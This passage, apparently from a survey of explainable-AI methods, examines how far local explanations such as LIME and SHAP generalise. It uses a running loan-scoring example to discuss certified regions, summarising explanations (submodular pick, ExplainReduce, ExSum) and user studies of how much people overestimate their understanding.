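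For uniform sampling, the guarantee follows from *v*, the share of the shell's volume in which the explanation fails. One random input misses that part with probability 1 − *v*, so all *Q* inputs miss it with probability (1 − *v*)^*Q*, which is at most e^(−*Qv*). With 1,000 queries, the probability of missing a violating part that fills 0.5% of the shell is at most e⁻⁵, about 0.7%. For a part that fills 0.1%, the bound is e⁻¹, about 37%, and reducing it to 1% would take about 4,600 queries. The other two strategies have similar bounds, which improve if one of the clouds lies close to the failures. Nobody knows *v* in advance, so Dhurandhar and colleagues estimate the probabilities from the fidelities they have sampled.

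If the model's output can change by at most *l* per unit of distance, part of the box can be checked without querying the model. When the weights match the model at the case, the explanation is guaranteed to stay within a tolerance *t* up to a distance of *t*/(‖*w*‖ + *l*), where ‖*w*‖ is the length of the vector of weights. This bound is very cautious. Among salaried loan applicants, the weight and *l* are both 2, so with a tolerance of 0.5 the formula covers only incomes within 0.5/4 = 0.125 of the explained applicant's, although 2*x* is right at every income.

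Dhurandhar and colleagues first tested the search on an artificial model for which they knew the correct half-width of the box. The explanation had a slope of 0.75 where the model's slope was 1, and the errors from different features added up, so the correct half-width with *d* features was 1/*d*. With 10,000 queries per box, all three strategies came within 20% of this for every *d* tested, up to 10,000. With 10,000 features, the strategies took between 5 seconds and 2 minutes, while a general-purpose optimiser adapted to the same task took 73 minutes. Uniform sampling was sufficient up to about 100 features, and the adaptive strategy did best at 10,000.

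They then applied Ecertify to LIME and SHAP explanations of image classifiers and of models trained on two tabular datasets. LIME's boxes were typically much larger than SHAP's. SHAP usually matches the model exactly at the explained case. For one applicant in HELOC, a home-equity credit dataset with 23 features, LIME's fidelity was only 0.87 at the applicant's own data, but it stayed above 0.75 over a wider region than SHAP's did. For another applicant, LIME's fidelity was below 0.75 even at the applicant's own data, so LIME had no valid box, while SHAP had one. An explanation can thus be less accurate on its own case but apply over a wider region, and whether that is worthwhile depends on the chosen threshold.

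Large certified boxes would let a bank reuse explanations. On HELOC, about a tenth of the usual number of LIME explanations covered the whole dataset, with less than 20% of the usual queries to the model. However, this experiment counted an applicant as covered if the 60% of their features that LIME ranked highest fell inside a box. Many of these applicants may have been outside the certified region, where the guarantee doesn't apply. Dhurandhar and colleagues found that the actual fidelities were above the threshold with high probability, which is better evidence for reuse than the certificate. Applicants inside a box also received explanations slightly more like the certified one, sharing 85% of the top five features on average, against 77% for applicants outside.

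### Large boxes with few people in them

The size of a box is a poor measure of how many cases it covers. Suppose the 23 features in a dataset like HELOC were independent and normally distributed. A box centred on the average applicant and extending one standard deviation in each direction would include about 68% of people on any single feature, but only about 0.015% on all 23. Correlations between real features would raise this share, but could also leave large parts of the box empty.

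The guarantee has the same problem, because *v* is a share of volume. In the two-feature example above, every real case lies on the line where the second feature is 0. A line has no volume, so uniform sampling would practically never test a real case. A violating part that fills 0.1% of a shell could contain most of the people in that shell. The search could also reject a box because of failures on inputs that never occur.

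A box can also be much smaller than the set of cases for which the weights are right. Suppose the type of employment in the loan example is coded as 0 or 1. A box around the salaried applicant with *x* = 1 contains only salaried people if its half-width is below 1. A larger box brings in self-employed people, for whom 2*x* is wrong. The largest valid box therefore covers incomes between 0 and 2, which is about 334 of the 740 applicants for whom the formula is right. Dhurandhar and colleagues suggest allowing a different width for each feature. In this example, that would let the region include all 700 salaried applicants.

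### Weights that are wrong about the cases they pick out

Instead of a box, Koriche, Lagniez and Tran (2026) use the weights themselves to define which inputs an explanation describes. Their inputs consist of yes-or-no features, coded as +1 and −1, and the model's output lies between −1 and 1. An explanation gives non-zero weights to at most *k* features, and the weighted sum must equal the model's output for the case it explains. It picks out every input with the same weighted sum as that case. They distinguish two errors:

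- the *fidelity error* is the average of (weighted sum − model's output)²/4 over all inputs in the neighbourhood;
- the *relevance error* is the average of (model's output − its output for the explained case)²/4 over only the inputs that the explanation picks out.

Dividing by 4 puts differences between outputs on a scale from 0 to 1. An explanation can have a low fidelity error but a much higher relevance error. Suppose an explanation adds half a point for each of two conditions that an applicant meets and subtracts half a point for each that they don't. Of 1,000 applicants, 250 meet both conditions, so the explanation implies an output of 1 for all of them. The model gives 1 to 200 of them and −1 to the other 50, and it agrees with the explanation on the remaining 750 applicants. The fidelity error is 50/1,000 = 5%, but the relevance error, which is the one that applicants who meet both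 conditions should rely on, is 50/250 = 20%.

Koriche and colleagues prove a limit on this gap:

relevance error ≤ (1 + e^(−σ))^*k* × fidelity error

The parameter σ sets how local the neighbourhood is. Each feature on which an input differs from the explained case makes the input e^σ times less likely, so σ = 0 gives all inputs the same probability. Inputs that match the case on all *k* chosen features have a total probability of at least 1/(1 + e^(−σ))^*k*. In the worst case the whole error falls on these inputs, so their error rate can be up to (1 + e^(−σ))^*k* times the overall fidelity error. With two features and σ = 0 this factor is 4, which the example above reaches exactly. With five features it is 32 at σ = 0, 4.8 at σ = 1 and 1.3 at σ = 3. But at σ = 3 a random input differs from the case on fewer than 5% of its features on average, so the low factor applies only to close neighbours.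 For a five-feature explanation meant for the whole population, the factor is 32, and the limit is uninformative once the fidelity error exceeds about 3%.

The inputs that an explanation covers may differ from one another. Suppose two features have equal weights and the explained applicant has only the first. Their contributions cancel, as they would for an applicant with only the second. The explanation therefore does not distinguish these two applicants, but an if-then rule naming both features would.

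Finding weights with the lowest relevance error is intractable for neural networks in general, so Koriche and colleagues minimise the fidelity error and rely on the limit. They compared two algorithms that do this against LIME on classification and regression tasks. LIME sometimes had the lower fidelity error, because its weights don't have to reproduce the model's output for the explained case. But both new algorithms had consistently lower relevance errors than LIME across different numbers of features, neighbourhood widths and sample sizes.

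## Summarising many individual explanations with a few

A bank that explained each of 1,000 applicants' scores separately would have too many explanations for anyone to read. Many of them would be nearly interchangeable, so a few could represent the rest. A smaller set is easier to read but fits fewer cases.

The earlier example of a model that outputs the square of its input, explained by tangents, shows how coverage can grow with the number of explanations. At a tolerance of 0.5, each tangent is right for inputs up to 0.71 away on either side. If the inputs follow a standard normal distribution and we space the tangents so that their ranges just meet, they cover these shares of the population:

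| Number of tangents | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | 52% | 84% | 97% | 99.5% | 99.96% |

The fifth tangent adds less than half a percentage point. In the loan example, 2*x* alone is right for 74% of applicants, and adding −*x* as a second explanation raises this to 100%. These figures assume that each case gets whichever explanation suits it best.

### Submodular pick covers features

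Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, the paper that introduced LIME, also propose a way to select a few of its explanations, which they call *submodular pick*. The user sets a budget *B*, the number of explanations they are willing to read. The method explains every case in a dataset and records *W*ᵢⱼ, the absolute weight of feature *j* in the explanation of case *i*. For text, it then computes the importance of each feature:

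*I*ⱼ = √(Σᵢ *W*ᵢⱼ)

The value of a selection *V* is the total importance of the features it shows:

c(V) = Σ *I*ⱼ, over all features *j* with a non-zero weight in at least one explanation in *V*

Finding the most valuable selection is NP-hard, so the method chooses greedily. It starts with no cases and repeatedly adds the one that increases c(V) most, until it has *B* cases. Each feature counts only once, so an explanation adds less if the selection already shows some of its features. Functions with diminishing returns like this are called submodular, and for this function the greedy selection achieves at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the highest possible value.

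Ribeiro and colleagues illustrate this with five documents and five words. After the method picks the second document, the third adds no new words, but the fifth does. Together, the second and fifth documents cover four of the five words.

The method doesn't measure how many cases the selected explanations are right about. Suppose the local explanations in the loan example give weight only to income, with a weight of 2 for salaried applicants and −1 for self-employed ones. Selecting any one applicant then gives the highest possible value, √(700 × 2 + 300 × 1) ≈ 41, and a second applicant adds nothing. With a budget of two, the method might select two salaried applicants, and the reader wouldn't learn that a higher income lowers some people's scores. Using absolute weights makes this worse because it removes the sign that distinguishes the two groups.

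The square root also gives rare features more influence than a plain sum would. A word with a weight of 1 in each of 100 explanations has an importance of 10. Ten words that each have a weight of 1 in just one explanation also have a total importance of 10, so covering them with one unusual document would add as much value as covering the common word.

Submodular pick did well in tests that involved finding suspicious features. In one, Ribeiro and colleagues showed people six online posts about Christianity and atheism, with explanations of two classifiers' predictions, and asked them to choose the better classifier. One classifier was more accurate on the original test data (94.0% against 88.6%) but less accurate on new websites (57.3% against 69.0%), because it relied on irrelevant words such as names. People chose the classifier that worked better on the new websites more often when submodular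 pick had selected the posts than when they were selected at random. But this doesn't show that people could have predicted either classifier's output for other posts, and they can draw poor conclusions from such selections.

### ExplainReduce covers cases

Seppäläinen, Guo and Puolamäki (2025), in *EXPLAINREDUCE*, select explanations by how well each one fits other cases. Their method works with any local explanation that can make predictions, such as a linear formula or a rule. It generates a large number of explanations and computes a *loss matrix* with one row per explanation and one column per case:

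*L*ᵢⱼ = the error of explanation *i* on case *j*

For a set of explanations *S* and a tolerance ε,

coverage(S, ε) = the share of cases *j* for which the smallest *L*ᵢⱼ, over the explanations *i* in *S*, is at most ε

The user chooses the number of explanations, *k*, and one of three objectives:

- *Max coverage* seeks the highest coverage.
- *Min loss* seeks the lowest average error, with each case using its best explanation in *S*.
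- *Balanced* maximises λ × coverage + (1 − λ) × the proportion by which *S* reduces an initial average error. Seppäläinen and colleagues set λ to 0.5.

In each version, a greedy algorithm repeatedly adds the explanation that most improves the objective, until it has *k* explanations. We can work through an example with an invented matrix of absolute errors, *k* = 2 and a tolerance of 0.5.

| Explanation | Case 1 | Case 2 | Case 3 | Case 4 | Case 5 | Case 6 | Covered | Average error |
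|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 1.55 |
| B | 3 | 3 | 3 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 3 | 1.55 |
| C | 3 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 3 | 4 | 1.27 |
| D | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.60 |

To maximise coverage, the algorithm first picks C, which covers four of the six cases. Adding A or B then covers one more, while D adds none, so the final pair covers five. The best pair is A and B, which covers all six, but the algorithm misses it because C covers more cases on its own than either A or B.

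For min loss, the algorithm picks D and then A or B, which gives an average error of 0.35 but covers only three cases. A and B would have been the best pair for this too, with an average error of 0.1. If the initial average error is 2, the balanced version picks the same explanations as max coverage.

For max coverage, the greedy selection is guaranteed to cover at least 1 − ((*k* − 1)/*k*)^*k* times as many cases as the best selection of *k* explanations. This fraction is 75% for two explanations, 67% for five, and never less than 63%. In the example, the greedy selection covered 5/6 (83%) as many cases as the best one. For min loss, the greedy selection is guaranteed to achieve at least 63% of the largest possible reduction in average error. Reducing the error from 2 to 0.35 achieves 87% of that reduction, but the remaining error is still 3.5 times that of the best pair.

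The greedy algorithm usually does much better than its guarantee. Seppäläinen and colleagues computed the best sets of five from 100 LIME explanations on four datasets, and the greedy algorithm's sets achieved on average 97–99% of the optimal coverage.

The researchers then ran ExplainReduce on twelve datasets, including air quality measurements, used car prices and particle collisions, with several methods for generating the local explanations. They measured fidelity mainly on cases they had not used to generate explanations. For most datasets, about five explanations matched or nearly matched the fidelity of a full set of 500, and sometimes exceeded it. The error fell quickly with the first few explanations and levelled off beyond five. They also did not need to explain every case first, because a random sample of a few hundred explanations usually contained five good ones.

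A selection can outperform the full set because these tests gave each new case the explanation of a nearby case. An explanation fitted to a single case may fail on its neighbours, while the selected explanations had already fitted many cases. On simulated data with four clusters, each following a different linear formula, ExplainReduce found four explanations close to the true formulas.

Seppäläinen and colleagues also compared the balanced version with submodular pick and with a method by Li, Cummings and Mintz (2022). The second method counts a case as covered if it lies within a fixed distance of an explained case. This is claimed coverage, since the model may behave differently on a nearby case. ExplainReduce matched or exceeded the fidelity of both methods and took seconds, while the distance-based method took hundreds or thousands of seconds.

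### Which explanation a new case gets

The coverage formula uses the best explanation in the set for each case. Identifying that explanation requires running the model on the case and comparing its output with what each explanation implies. A reader who is trying to predict the output can't do this.

As an extreme example, take five "explanations" of the loan model that each assign the same score to everyone, either −2, −1, 0, 1 or 2. At a tolerance of 0.5, at least one of them is right for every applicant with a score between −2.5 and 2.5. This includes 79% of salaried applicants and 99% of self-employed ones, for a coverage of 85%. But the five constants are useless to anyone who doesn't already know an applicant's score. The formula 2*x* covers only 74%, but a reader can learn something from it about how the model uses income.

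ExplainReduce therefore needs a rule for assigning explanations to new cases. It finds the training case whose features are closest to the new case's and uses the explanation assigned to it. Seppäläinen and colleagues acknowledge that this approach has obvious limitations, though it worked reasonably well in their experiments. They recommend choosing a distance measure that suits the data.

If the assignment is poor, two explanations can be worse than one. Suppose the bank's records contain so many irrelevant features that an applicant's nearest neighbour is no more likely than a random applicant to have the same type of employment. The coverage formula still gives 100% for the set of 2*x* and −*x*. But 30% of salaried applicants would get the self-employed explanation, −*x*, and 70% of self-employed applicants would get the salaried one, 2*x*. The assigned explanation would be right for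 only about 64% of applicants, including those whose incomes are so close to average that either explanation is right. Giving everyone 2*x* would be right for 74%.

This problem may partly explain the results for Adult, a census dataset on which a neural network predicted whether people earn more than $50,000. A single linear model had a lower error on test cases than the full set of local explanations, but it covered fewer of the training cases (about 60%). Coverage was calculated with the best explanation for each training case, whereas test error was calculated with the explanation from each test case's nearest neighbour. The local explanations may also have fitted chance patterns in the training data. Average error and coverage can favour different explanations even on the same cases, as the comparison of 2*x* with 1.1*x* showed.

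### Merging rules

Rules avoid some of this difficulty because their conditions define where they apply. Suppose one local rule is that the bank approves salaried applicants with incomes between 0 and 1, and another is the same for incomes between 1 and 2. We can merge them into a single rule for incomes between 0 and 2, which covers 334 people and is still always right.

Other merges lose precision. The rules "salaried, with above-average income" and "self-employed, with below-average income" correctly predict approval for 350 and 150 applicants, respectively. If they can be merged only by dropping the conditions on which they differ, the merged rule predicts approval for everyone and is wrong about 500 other applicants. A merged rule should therefore be tested on all the cases it covers, including those that neither original rule covered.

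GLocalX, which Mattia Setzu and colleagues published in 2021, merges local rules step by step into a smaller set that describes a whole classifier. Seppäläinen and colleagues tested it on rules from LORE. When several rules applied to a new case, they used the most accurate one. ExplainReduce had similar fidelity overall, though GLocalX was slightly better on one dataset. But the comparison isn't very informative, because the individual rules were such weak predictors that a handful chosen by any of the methods did as well as the full set.

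Cavalcante and Rocha (2026), in *From Abductive Explanations to Global Logical Rules for Node Classification in SGCs*, learn new rules from local explanations instead of merging existing ones. Their method explains models that classify the nodes of a network. In the Cora dataset, for example, the nodes are 2,708 documents linked by citations, and the model assigns each document to one of seven classes. It uses the words in the document and in documents up to two links away. The method has three steps:

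1. For each document, start with all the words the model can use and remove them one at a time, keeping only those needed to guarantee the predicted class. The result is an abductive explanation, which for Cora contains a median of 32 words, counting a word again for each document it appears in.
2. Record how many links away each of these words is, but not which document it comes from, so that explanations of different documents become comparable.
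3. Train one decision tree to predict the model's class from these records. Each path through the tree is a rule.

They compared this with LogicXGNN, an earlier method that also produces rules, using the same maximum tree depth for both. Fidelity here is the share of test nodes for which the rules predict the same class as the model.

| Dataset | New method: fidelity | New method: rules | LogicXGNN: fidelity | LogicXGNN: rules |
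|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 90.7% | 77 | 78.6% | 318 |
| Citeseer | 83.5% | 72 | 76.6% | 445 |
| PubMed | 99.9% | 31 | 69.7% | 153 |

On Cora, the ten broadest rules applied to 80% of the documents, compared with 35% for LogicXGNN. A reader could therefore use ten rules of about eight conditions each to learn how the model treats most documents, although Cavalcante and Rocha don't report how often those rules are right.

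The fidelity figures may be inflated, because the tree's inputs depend on the model's predictions, which the tree is meant to match. The records include a word only if it helped guarantee the class the model predicted, so the recorded words may reveal that class. Checking whether a rule applies to a new document also requires first running the model and computing the document's explanation, so the rules are less useful for anticipating new predictions than for summarising past ones.

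### Clustering attributions

Another way to summarise feature attributions is to group similar ones and look at a few from each group. Spectral relevance analysis (SpRAy), which Sebastian Lapuschkin and colleagues introduced in 2019, does this for image classifiers. For each image, it computes a map of how much each pixel contributed to the prediction. It then shrinks the maps to a common size and clusters them. Among photographs a classifier had labelled as horses, one cluster of maps highlighted a tag in the corner naming the photograph's source. The classifier had learned to recognise the tag because many horse photographs in its training data had one.

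The size of a cluster shows how many cases have similar attributions, which submodular pick doesn't show. But the model may treat those cases differently. A salaried loan applicant with *x* = −0.5 and a self-employed applicant with *x* = 1 both have a score of −1. A method that attributes the whole score to income would give both an attribution of −1, so they would fall in the same cluster, even though a higher income would raise one score and lower the other. Testing each cluster's explanation on its members would reveal the difference.

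### How alike a method's explanations are

Before summarising a set of explanations, it helps to know how much they differ. *Axiomatic Explainer Globalness via Optimal Transport* (Hill, Bone and colleagues, 2025) proposes a score for this, *Wasserstein Globalness*. The score treats each explanation as a point with one coordinate per feature, and compares the distribution of these points with a uniform one. It ranges from fully local, when a method's explanations are spread evenly over all the possibilities, to fully global, when the method gives every case the same explanation.

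They begin with six axioms that any such score should satisfy:

1. It is never negative.
2. It changes continuously as the distribution of explanations changes.
3. Mixing two sets of explanations never gives a score higher than the weighted average of their separate scores.
4. It is zero only if the explanations are uniformly distributed.
5. It is highest when all the explanations are identical.
6. It stays the same under any transformation that preserves the distances between explanations, such as a reflection, but not under every transformation that changes them.

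Entropy, a common measure of how spread out a distribution is, fails the sixth axiom because it depends on how probable the explanations are, not on how far apart they are. Hill and colleagues give the example of a feature-selection method with two equally common explanations. Entropy is the same whether the explanations differ on one feature or two. In a numerical example, explanations clustered around −12 and 3. Taking absolute values moved the clusters closer together, to 12 and 3. Entropy stayed at 2.09, while Wasserstein Globalness rose from 0.43 to 0.60.

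Their score is based on the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far one would have to move the points of one distribution to turn it into another. In the version they use for experiments,

G = the minimum, over all ways of pairing explanations *e* with uniform points *u*, of √(average of d(*e*, *u*)²)

Here d is the distance between two points. For feature attributions, the explanations are first shifted to have mean zero, and the uniform points fill a ball whose radius is the length of the longest explanation from any method compared. Dividing G by its value for identical explanations rescales it so that 1 means fully global.

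In the loan example, the income weights are 2 for 70% of applicants and −1 for 30%. Subtracting the mean of 1.1 gives 0.9 and −2.1. The uniform points run from −2 to 2, and the best pairing matches the lowest 30% of them with −2.1 and the rest with 0.9. The average squared distance is 0.70, compared with 1.33 for identical explanations, so the score is √(0.70/1.33) ≈ 0.73. A method that gave everyone the weight 1.1 would score 1, although its formula is right for only 35% of applicants. The score is therefore only useful alongside a measure of fidelity.

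A high score doesn't always mean that explanations are alike, either. If half the weights were 2 and half were −2, the average squared distance would again be 1.33, and these opposite explanations would score 1. With two features, the score can exceed 1. If half the explanations are (1, 0) and half are (−1, 0), the average squared distance from uniform points in a disc of radius 1 is 0.65, compared with 0.50 for identical explanations. The score is then 1.14, which violates the third and fifth axioms. Hill and colleagues offer a proof that their score satisfies all six axioms, but for the third and fifth, the proof leaves out the step that shifts the mean to zero.

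In experiments by Hill and colleagues, the score mostly behaved as intended. They smoothed attributions by averaging them over randomly altered copies of each input, and more smoothing gave higher scores. Adding images from more classes generally lowered the scores. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, several methods were almost equally faithful but differed in globalness. They recommend choosing the most global method in such cases, because each of its explanations should be informative about more inputs.

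The most global methods were not always the most faithful. They tended to do well on a small survey dataset about divorce. Less global methods did better on more complex images, although the least global did relatively poorly there. Hill and colleagues also trained a classifier on simulated data with two equally large clusters, where a different feature determined the class in each cluster. Integrated Gradients, which computes a separate attribution for each case, had very low globalness but identified the relevant feature most accurately. SAGE, which gives every case the same attribution, scored 1 for globalness but had low accuracy, because no single attribution could be right for both clusters.

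## What people conclude from a few explained cases

A bank employee who reads explanations of three applicants' scores usually wants to know how the model treats applicants in general. If the three are picked at random, there is a 34% chance that all of them are salaried, and the employee may then conclude that a higher income always helps. The three explanations are correct, but the conclusion is false for the 300 self-employed applicants. *Your Model Is Unfair, Are You Even Aware?* (2025) points out that local explanations require people to infer the broader pattern from individual examples.

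Zhou, Ribeiro and Shah (2022) argue in *EXSUM* that people rarely study a local explanation to learn about only one input. Someone who finds that a chest X-ray classifier relied on a hospital's watermark wants to know whether it would do so for any image with that watermark. A doctor who learns of a possible sign of cancer from a model wants to look for it in new patients. Yet people usually generalize from explanations informally. They judge a model's accuracy by counting its errors on a test set, not from one correct prediction, and Zhou and colleagues propose a similar count for beliefs that people draw from explanations.

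### Stating a belief as a rule

Their framework, ExSum (short for "explanation summary"), applies to feature attributions. In their experiments, the features are the words of a text. An ExSum rule has two parts, a condition that picks out certain words and a range in which the attributions of those words should lie. Three measures describe how good a rule is:

coverage = the probability that the rule applies to a random word

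validity = the probability that a word's attribution lies in the range, for a random word to which the rule applies

sharpness = 1 − the probability that the attribution of a word drawn from the whole dataset lies in the range

If the range varies from word to word, sharpness is averaged over the words to which the rule applies. Without a measure of sharpness, anyone could write a perfect rule, because attributions in these experiments run from −1 to 1 and a rule with that range is always valid. Such a rule has a sharpness of 0. If the words a rule picks out were no different from other words, its validity would be 100% minus its sharpness.

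Coverage here is a form of claimed coverage, and validity is a form of precision. However, both are measured over words rather than cases, and a rule is correct when it predicts the attribution, not the model's output. If an attribution method misrepresents the model, even a highly valid summary of its attributions will misrepresent the model.

Zhou and colleagues give an example using RoBERTa, a language model fine-tuned to classify sentences as positive or negative. For one sentence, SHAP gave "memorable" an attribution of 0.48, the highest of any word, and "for" an attribution of −0.02. A reader might conclude that the model relies on very positive words and ignores words with little meaning.

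The first half of this belief becomes the rule that every word more positive than "memorable" has an attribution between 0.48 and 1. The dataset's sentiment scores determine which words qualify, such as "flawless" and "charming". The rule covers 1.6% of words and is valid for only 3.1% of those, or about one word in 2,000 overall. Its sharpness is 99.8%, because only 0.2% of all words have such high attributions. The belief has some basis, since very positive words are about 15 times as likely as other words to reach 0.48.

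Extending the range down to −0.01 raises validity to 90.4% but cuts sharpness to 28.6%. About 71% of all words have attributions in this wider range, so we learn little more from the rule than that very positive words rarely make a prediction noticeably more negative.

The second half of the belief was more accurate but still wrong about many words. Zhou and colleagues counted a word as ignored if its attribution was between −0.05 and 0.05, and tested the belief on stop words, which are common words such as "the" and "of". It held for 64% of them. To reach 90%, they had to widen the range to −0.07 to 0.12 on average. They think the range leans towards positive values because SHAP measures a word's effect by hiding it. Hiding a stop word makes a sentence ungrammatical, and the model seems to treat ungrammatical sentences as more negative.

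### Beliefs based on one, ten or thirty sentences

"Memorable" is a single example, so Zhou and colleagues also tested this kind of generalisation systematically. They looked at the explanations of 1, 10 or 30 sentences, derived rules from them, and checked the rules on 1,910 other sentences. No people took part. Instead, three procedures stood in for different kinds of reader:

- A reader with prior beliefs expects positive words to have high attributions and stop words to have attributions near zero, and adjusts these expectations to the sentences inspected.
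- A reader without prior beliefs takes the range that contains the middle 90% of the attributions seen for each of these two groups of words.
- A very cautious reader makes a separate rule for each word seen, with a margin of 0.03 on either side of its observed attributions.

The table gives the average validity over five random selections of sentences, followed in brackets by the validity expected by chance.

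| Rule | 1 sentence | 10 sentences | 30 sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prior belief, positive words | 63% (43%) | 71% (48%) | 66% (44%) |
| Prior belief, stop words | 58% (47%) | 56% (44%) | 57% (45%) |
| Observed range, positive words | 45% (44%) | 75% (68%) | 82% (74%) |
| Observed range, stop words | 73% (67%) | 84% (75%) | 86% (76%) |
| Separate rule for each word | 41% (32%) | 68% (52%) | 78% (61%) |

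A single sentence is not enough. The observed range for positive words was no better than chance on average, and its validity had a standard deviation of 32 percentage points across sentences. Even with ten sentences, only the observed range for stop words was valid more than 80% of the time.

Reading more sentences helped the readers without prior beliefs, but mostly because their ranges became wider. With 30 sentences, the observed ranges were still only 8 to 10 points better than chance. Prior beliefs didn't improve with more sentences, and Zhou and colleagues conclude that strong beliefs about a model can mislead people. That conclusion seems a little too strong for the belief about positive words, which did better relative to chance than any other rule in the table. Its validity is low partly because its range is narrow.

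The cautious reader had the best results among those without prior beliefs. But after 30 sentences this reader needed more than 500 rules, and similar words often had very different ranges. The rules covered only 51% of the words in new sentences, because the rest had not appeared in the sentences inspected.

Zhou and colleagues also repeated the test with sentences chosen by submodular pick, which favours explanations that together show many important features. Validity was lower than with random selection in 10 of 15 comparisons across the five kinds of rule and three numbers of sentences. With 10 sentences, for instance, the validity of the observed range for stop words fell from 84% to 72%. This is probably because submodular pick selects for variety and so under-represents common words. But it raised the coverage of the word-by-word rules, from 41% to 49% with 10 sentences. A varied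 selection may therefore be good for discovering what a model can do, but a random one is probably better for learning what it usually does.

### A summary with nine rules

Zhou and colleagues then wrote a better summary by hand, using 300 sentences and software that adjusts the ranges automatically. It has nine rules, for groups such as negations, people's names, stop words and weakly positive words. When two rules match the same word, the one with higher priority applies. Together the rules cover every word, with a validity of 89.4% and a sharpness of 26.2% on 1,910 held-out sentences. Chance alone would give a validity of roughly 75%, so the summary is a modest improvement.

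A single range for all words can't do better than chance, because its validity and the validity expected by chance are both the share of all words whose attributions fall in that range. An informative summary therefore needs several rules that separate words the model treats differently, and some of the nine rules do this much better than others. Strongly negative adjectives have attributions between −1 and −0.06 in 91.6% of cases, compared with 16.5% expected by chance. The rule for weakly positive words has a validity of 91.2%, but 88.7% would be expected by chance, so it adds very little information.

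Zhou and colleagues also corrected some of their first impressions by writing rules. After looking at a few sentences, they thought that people's names had positive attributions. When they tested this, the names mostly had attributions close to zero, on either side.

A second test used BERT, another language model, to judge whether two questions mean the same thing, and LIME instead of SHAP to explain its judgments. Eleven handwritten rules covered all the words, with a validity of 90.0% and a sharpness of 29.1%. Giving each word its own range around its average attribution, at about the same sharpness, produced more than 2,000 rules, which covered only 82.3% of the words in new questions and had a validity of 84.4%. Averages for single words do poorly here because a word's effect depends on the other question. The handwritten rules could allow for this, for example by predicting that a word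 that appears in both questions has a similar attribution in each. The two attributions were usually within 0.07 of each other when the model judged that the questions had different meanings, but the margin had to be 0.18 when it judged that they had the same meaning.

Each set of rules took about three hours to write, even with the software. The rules also depend on which word properties people think to include, such as sentiment scores, and missing an important one makes the summary worse. If the model relies on combinations of words, simple rules may not predict the attributions for single words at all. Both models are small, older classifiers, so there is little reason to expect the percentages to carry over to current language models. The general method should carry over to any feature attributions, because it only requires someone to state a belief precisely and check it on new cases.

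### Overestimated understanding

ExSum's tests used formulas as readers, but in *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!*, Chromik, Eiband and colleagues (2021) studied real people. They suspected an *illusion of explanatory depth*, the tendency to think that one understands how something works until one has to explain it. The psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil described this illusion in 2002, using everyday devices and natural phenomena.

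Participants acted as private lenders on a loan website. A random forest predicted each borrower's risk of default from seven features, and a table showed 16 loan requests with the SHAP value of each feature in red or blue. Participants could load 16 different requests or enter an imaginary one to see its prediction. Forty people took part in sessions with a moderator, and 107 crowd workers took part online without one. Most had little practical knowledge of AI.

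Participants explored the table for up to ten minutes, then wrote 50 to 100 words on how the model makes predictions in general. They then answered eight questions about its predictions for individual borrowers. In six, they chose one of five ranges of predicted risk, and in the other two, they picked which of three borrowers had the highest or lowest predicted risk. Finally, they saw how many answers they had got right. At each stage, they rated their understanding from 1 to 7. The crowd workers also gave a rating before they saw any explanations.

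| Average self-rating | Moderated | Crowd workers |
|---|---|---|
| Predictions without explanations | – | 4.33 |
| After exploring explanations | 4.60 | 4.75 |
| After writing about the model | 3.95 | 4.61 |
| After answering the questions | 4.10 | 4.63 |
| After seeing the results | 3.73 | 3.64 |

The explanations made crowd workers feel they understood the model better, but after seeing their results, they rated their understanding lower than before the explanations. On average, the moderated group answered 2.85 of the eight questions correctly and the crowd workers 2.66. Guessing would give about 1.9, so people had learned only a little.

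Writing down their beliefs significantly lowered the moderated participants' ratings, but not the crowd workers'. Crowd workers also spent less time exploring the explanations (an average of 3.8 minutes, versus 9.8) and were more confident in their answers. Having to state a general belief may therefore help people notice gaps in it, but only if they make some effort.

Chromik and colleagues conclude that people understood the reasons given for single predictions but struggled to judge how representative they were. Six participants thought aloud as they worked. One decided that credit history determined the prediction, then loaded more requests and found an exception. Others remembered fragments, for example, that self-employed people in rural areas are high-risk, but overlooked another feature that mattered, such as gender. Some said they didn't know when to generalise from an unusual case.

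The selection of cases probably made this harder. Each table of 16 requests included four from each combination of predicted and actual outcome, so the model was wrong about half of the requests shown, compared with only 17% in its validation data. Even people who generalised carefully from the table would have been relying on an unusual set of borrowers.

The experiment is good evidence that people overestimated what they had learned, but weaker evidence that local explanations caused this. Every participant saw explanations before the test, so it is unclear how people without them would have scored. A low score on a hard test would probably lower anyone's confidence. The ratings would also be more informative if another group had read a global explanation of the same model.

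### The preference for broad patterns

One of the participants who thought aloud was looking for "global heuristics that always apply". This fits the psychologist Tania Lombrozo's argument that people favour explanations that are simple and account for many observations. In experiments that she and Joseph Williams published in 2010, people learned to sort robots into two types. An obvious feature classified most of the robots correctly, and a less obvious one classified all of them. People asked to explain why each robot belonged to its type were more likely to discover the feature that worked for every robot than people who described the robots.

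Looking for broad patterns can therefore lead people to better rules, but it can also mislead them. In *The Hazards of Explanation* (2013), Williams, Lombrozo and Bob Rehder found that asking people to explain what they saw made learning harder when the patterns had exceptions, because people overgeneralised.

Many machine-learning models are more like this second case. In the loan example, someone who looks for one rule about income might settle on 2*x* and treat the self-employed applicants, who are 30% of the population, as oddities. These experiments didn't involve explanations of models, so it is uncertain how strongly the preference affects people who read SHAP values. The preference is still a plausible reason why a few similar cases can convince people so quickly, and it complicates the advice to have people write down their general beliefs. Writing can reveal gaps, as it did for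 the moderated group, but it might also encourage people to state a neater pattern than the cases support, so someone should then test the belief on other cases.

### Local and global explanations compared

Giving people a global explanation would spare them the generalisation, but it doesn't always serve them better. Dodge, Liao and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Models*, compared the two scales by asking people to judge fairness. They recruited 160 crowd workers in the United States and showed each of them six defendants, along with a logistic regression's prediction of whether each would reoffend. Each participant saw one of four styles of explanation:

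- a global list of how strongly each feature counts for or against reoffending;
- a global summary of how often people in each category, such as an age group, had the predicted outcome;
- a local list of the changes to this defendant's features that would reverse the prediction;
- a local comparison with identical or similar defendants in the training data.

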